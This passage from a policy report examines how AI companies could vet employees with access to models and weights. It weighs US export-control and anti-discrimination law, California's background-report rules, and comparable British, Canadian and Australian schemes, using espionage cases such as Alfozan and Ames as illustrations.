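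None of this applies to a US company's own foreign staff. An American AI company that wanted to show weapons data to the Indian engineer would need State Department permission, however well it had screened him. Under the section, the government has trusted foreign employers to judge people by their contacts for fifteen years, but extending the same trust to American employers would take a new rule.

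### What federal help could add

Companies can check lists and ask questions, but they cannot see intelligence files. The FBI may know that someone who looks like a venture capitalist to an AI company is a recruiter. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, shared threat intelligence, joint tests of defences and better physical security at data centres.

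The agencies can therefore meet the order without vetting anyone. The deadline fell in early October, and by December there appeared to be no public sign that any agency had begun to vet AI companies' staff. The provision also covers only private companies, so a university lab that holds unpublished weights would get no help under it.

Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about each person's access. This would protect intelligence sources, but an engineer could lose her job because of a file that neither she nor her employer had read. The file could also be about someone else, since people with common names are easy to confuse. A workable scheme would need someone outside the investigating agency to read the file and hear appeals, which the memorandum does not provide for.

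### What discrimination law allows

Employers cannot simply use export rules as a reason to hire only citizens. The Immigration and Nationality Act (8 USC 1324b) restricts hiring and firing based on citizenship, immigration status or national origin. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) points out that the export rules contain no hiring requirements. They control what an employer may show to whom. A company can therefore hire someone and then apply for a licence, or give the person work that doesn't require one.

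Several companies have got this wrong. Covington's *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under US Export Control and Anti-Discrimination Laws* (2024), a law firm's guide, describes the main cases:

| Employer | What the Justice Department alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, rocket engines | It limited 12 mechanic jobs to US citizens because it misread the ITAR | $37,008 penalty, 2021 |
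| General Motors | It made permanent residents show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment | $365,000 penalty, 2023 |
| SpaceX | It discouraged and rejected refugees and people with asylum, believing export law required this | Lawsuit, 2023; the government moved to drop it in February 2025 |

General Motors settled with the Justice Department but denied breaking the law. The penalties are small for companies of this size, and the end of the SpaceX case suggests that the current administration is less eager to bring such cases. But the law has not changed, and applicants can file complaints themselves.

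Most of the people in these cases needed no licence. The ban on citizenship discrimination protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents, but not workers on temporary visas. Covington adds that a company may choose never to apply for export licences and turn away anyone who would need one, as long as the job posting makes this clear and the policy covers every applicant. An AI company with such a policy could lawfully refuse a job with controlled chip designs to a French citizen on a work visa, but not to a Chinese refugee, who needs no licence. Turning away Chinese applicants in particular could also break the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars discrimination by national origin, with an exception for some national security requirements.

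Graded vetting fits anti-discrimination laws better than a citizenship rule does, provided that a person's job determines whether they are vetted. An employer can ask everyone who can move model weights the same questions about foreign contacts, whereas asking only foreign-born staff would invite a lawsuit. Covington recommends deciding which jobs involve controlled material before applications arrive. A compliance officer outside the hiring team can then check each person's status and report only whether they need a licence, so hiring managers never see anyone's nationality.

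### California's law on background reports

Most leading US AI companies are based in California. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that buys a report on someone's character or background must describe the inquiry in writing, get the person's written permission and offer them a copy of the report.

Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these duties can stop companies from checking for foreign influence at all, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. The report would show a real spy which of his contacts the investigators had found, but an honest applicant could use it to correct mistakes, such as a photograph of someone else. Khawam and Schnabel want Congress to override the state's procedural rules for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave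 them in force for everyone else.

The obstacle may be smaller than Lyons suggested. The duties that Khawam and Schnabel describe apply to reports from outside firms, so a company with its own investigators, as Anthropic increasingly has, may be able to do more of the checking itself. The law would most affect smaller companies and universities, which would have to buy the reports.

### Chinese staff would still need licences

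The proposal's largest gap concerns Chinese nationals, the largest group of foreign-trained AI researchers. They have no licence exception like those for nationals of partner countries, so even if they passed a company's checks, they would still have to wait months for a licence, and the ITAR's policy of denial would still apply to weapons data.

Deemed-export licensing already involves checking individuals, and outright refusals are rare. Nationality determines who must be checked, and the main burden is the wait. One reform would let approved employers carry out the checks. BIS made a similar proposal in October 2008 but never adopted it. The proposal would have created an exception for technology transfers within companies that had a control plan and screened their staff.

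Vetting an AI company's employees also does not cover its customers. In June, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to find out which foreign nationals on their staff could reach the two models, including through sales software, coding tools and automated agents. Anthropic could not have interviewed those people, so the realistic choices are identity checks on accounts, limits on what the model will do, and monitoring for misuse.

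A company's own vetting would not have protected it from the June letter either, because the letter covered every foreign person regardless of record. BIS could write such a letter to exempt staff who had passed an agreed check. On June 26, it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5, but the published terms did not mention such a check.

### Britain tests nationality and subject

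Other countries have faced the same choice, mostly in universities. Britain started the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) in 2007. It requires foreign students to get a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can get a visa for postgraduate work in certain sensitive subjects. The government added work relevant to advanced conventional weapons in 2020 and extended the scheme to visiting and employed researchers in 2021. At research level, the scheme covers computer science and artificial intelligence, among other subjects.

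Whether researchers must apply depends on their nationality. Citizens of the European Union, the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and a few other countries are exempt. Everyone else submits a research proposal, an employment history, publications and sources of funding, and officials assess each applicant. Approval covers one project at one institution, so a student who changes topic may have to apply again.

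Applicants have had to allow at least 30 working days, and longer in the busy summer months. Figures obtained by the Guardian show that the Foreign Office rejected 1,104 scientists and postgraduates in 2022, up from 128 in 2020 and 13 in 2016. Part of the rise must come from extending the certificate requirement to researchers in 2021. Officials seldom explain a refusal in any detail, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 1,104 had worrying ties and how many were refused only because of where they had studied.

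### Canada tests affiliation

Canada's policy on sensitive research, in force since May 2024, restricts funding based on researchers' institutional ties rather than their citizenship. The government lists sensitive fields, including artificial intelligence, and about 100 research organisations in China, Iran and Russia that it links to military or security bodies. The federal research councils will not fund a project that aims to advance a listed field if anyone working on it currently has a post at a listed organisation or receives funding from one. Researchers certify their compliance when they apply.

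An affiliation test is quick because it needs no investigation, and a researcher can pass it by giving up the affiliation. But without an investigation, the test relies on people telling the truth. It also does not cover work that companies pay for, and it lets through former students of listed universities.

Canadian visa officers also consider future risks. In December 2023 the Federal Court upheld the refusal of a study permit to Yuekang Li, a Chinese graduate of Beihang University who planned to take an engineering doctorate at the University of Waterloo. Without accusing Li of having spied, the officer refused him because of his field, his old university and the risk that Beijing would later press him for information. A Chinese applicant can do very little to disprove such a risk.

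### Australia tests citizenship and technology

Australia followed the American approach. Its Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 made it an offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to supply controlled technology to a foreign person inside Australia without a permit. Australia made the change partly to secure easier defence trade with the United States and Britain under the AUKUS pact. Citizens and permanent residents of 25 listed countries are exempt, as are most transfers to British and American recipients, and the offence does not cover fundamental research.

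Australia's offences have applied only since March 2025, which is too short a time to judge delays or refusals. General-purpose AI models are not on the country's control list, so the law mostly affects laboratories that work on chips, sensors, quantum devices and weapons.

The table compares how these rules would treat a Chinese citizen with no ties to any military institution and an American professor who holds a visiting post at Beihang.

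| Rule | What it tests | Chinese citizen without military ties | American with a post at Beihang |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deemed-export rule | Technology and latest citizenship or permanent residence | Licence for technology controlled for China | No licence, unless he receives the technology on Beihang's behalf |
| British ATAS | Nationality and subject, then the person's background | Certificate needed for AI research | No certificate |
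| Canadian grant policy | Field and current affiliation | Eligible | Ineligible for grants in sensitive fields |
| Australian 2024 law | Technology and citizenship or permanent residence | Permit for listed technology | Usually no permit |

Only the Canadian test catches the professor, who has an open tie to a university close to China's defence industry, while the other three catch the Chinese citizen, who has no such tie. Affiliation is a better guide than nationality for an employer trying to identify people who have a relationship with a foreign military. But checking affiliation would not identify a person whom a government could pressure through her family, which is the case that supporters of nationality rules worry about most.

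### People change after the company hires them

Vetting is weakest against pressure that begins after someone is hired. An engineer may have no troubling contacts when she joins, then three years later get a call threatening her brother's job. Anthropic warned in its securities filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join. It also expects people to keep applying under false identities, which checking names against lists will not catch.

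The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the former OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room, is a useful test of checks on individuals. He has not been tried, and his lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case, according to *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026). *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that he had studied at MIT, worked at Meta, held a green card and lived in the United States for more than a decade. He was also a part-time partner in a venture capital fund for Middle Eastern technology. He would have passed a status and list check. A review of his contacts would probably have turned up the fund, but many honest engineers have such ties.

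Prosecutors say the more serious contacts continued while he worked at OpenAI. They allege that throughout 2025 and 2026 he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with the Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him, and said he would not leave until his shares vested (ABC News, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026). Only repeated checks could have caught this, and only if he had disclosed the messages or the company had found other signs of them.

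Alfozan's alleged method raises another problem for graded vetting. Hiding a recorder behind a television requires no access to a model, and he had a mid-level job, so a company that based its checks on access to models and weights might have given him one of the lighter ones. The definition of access has to include the rooms people can enter and the conversations they can overhear, which puts many more employees in the stricter group.

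Even US government security clearances can fail to catch a spy. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow. A nationality rule would not have stopped him either, because he was born in the United States. His case supports logging, limits on copying and two-person approval for everyone, since those controls do not depend on judging correctly who is trustworthy.

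### When a contact check becomes a nationality check

Critics from the other side expect vetting to produce the same exclusions with more paperwork. Almost every Chinese engineer has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, including her parents. If that contact counts against her, as it would under the presumption in section 126.18, the check in effect penalizes her for her nationality. US clearance decisions show the same tendency. The appeal board for defence contractors' clearances has long held that applicants with close relatives in a hostile country, all of them US citizens, carry a very heavy burden of persuasion.

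Employees would also change their behaviour to pass the checks. An engineer who knows that each trip to see her grandmother is recorded may stop going, or stop reporting the trips, which makes the records less useful. The NIH investigations had a similar effect on collaborations with China, and questions about family would affect more of a person's life than questions about grants.

Refusing people can also harm security. Donovan (2026), in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*, argues from experience as a White House research-security official that a rejected scientist keeps the idea and has a new reason to take it elsewhere. The standard example is Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, whom the United States detained and deported in the 1950s on suspicion of communist sympathies and who then built China's missile programme. One extreme case cannot show how often this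 happens. But an AI researcher who knows an unpublished training method still knows it after she is dismissed, whether the reason was a background check or her passport. Either check does much less damage if it happens before she learns the method.

Donovan also warns that start-ups and smaller universities cannot afford to vet all their employees. If working with the best models required vetting, the largest companies would keep their foreign staff, while smaller laboratories would find it cheaper to hire only people who need no check.

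How closely a check on applicants' contacts resembles a nationality rule depends on which contacts count. Undisclosed payments from a foreign military, a hidden second job or a false employment history are things a person did, and they are rare among honest applicants of any origin. Having parents in Wuhan is not something a person did, and it is not rare among honest Chinese applicants. An employer could refuse applicants for the undisclosed ties and false histories, but respond to family ties with tighter controls on what the person can copy. It could also count refusals by nationality. If it turned away nearly all its Chinese applicants and hardly any others, it would still be running a nationality rule.
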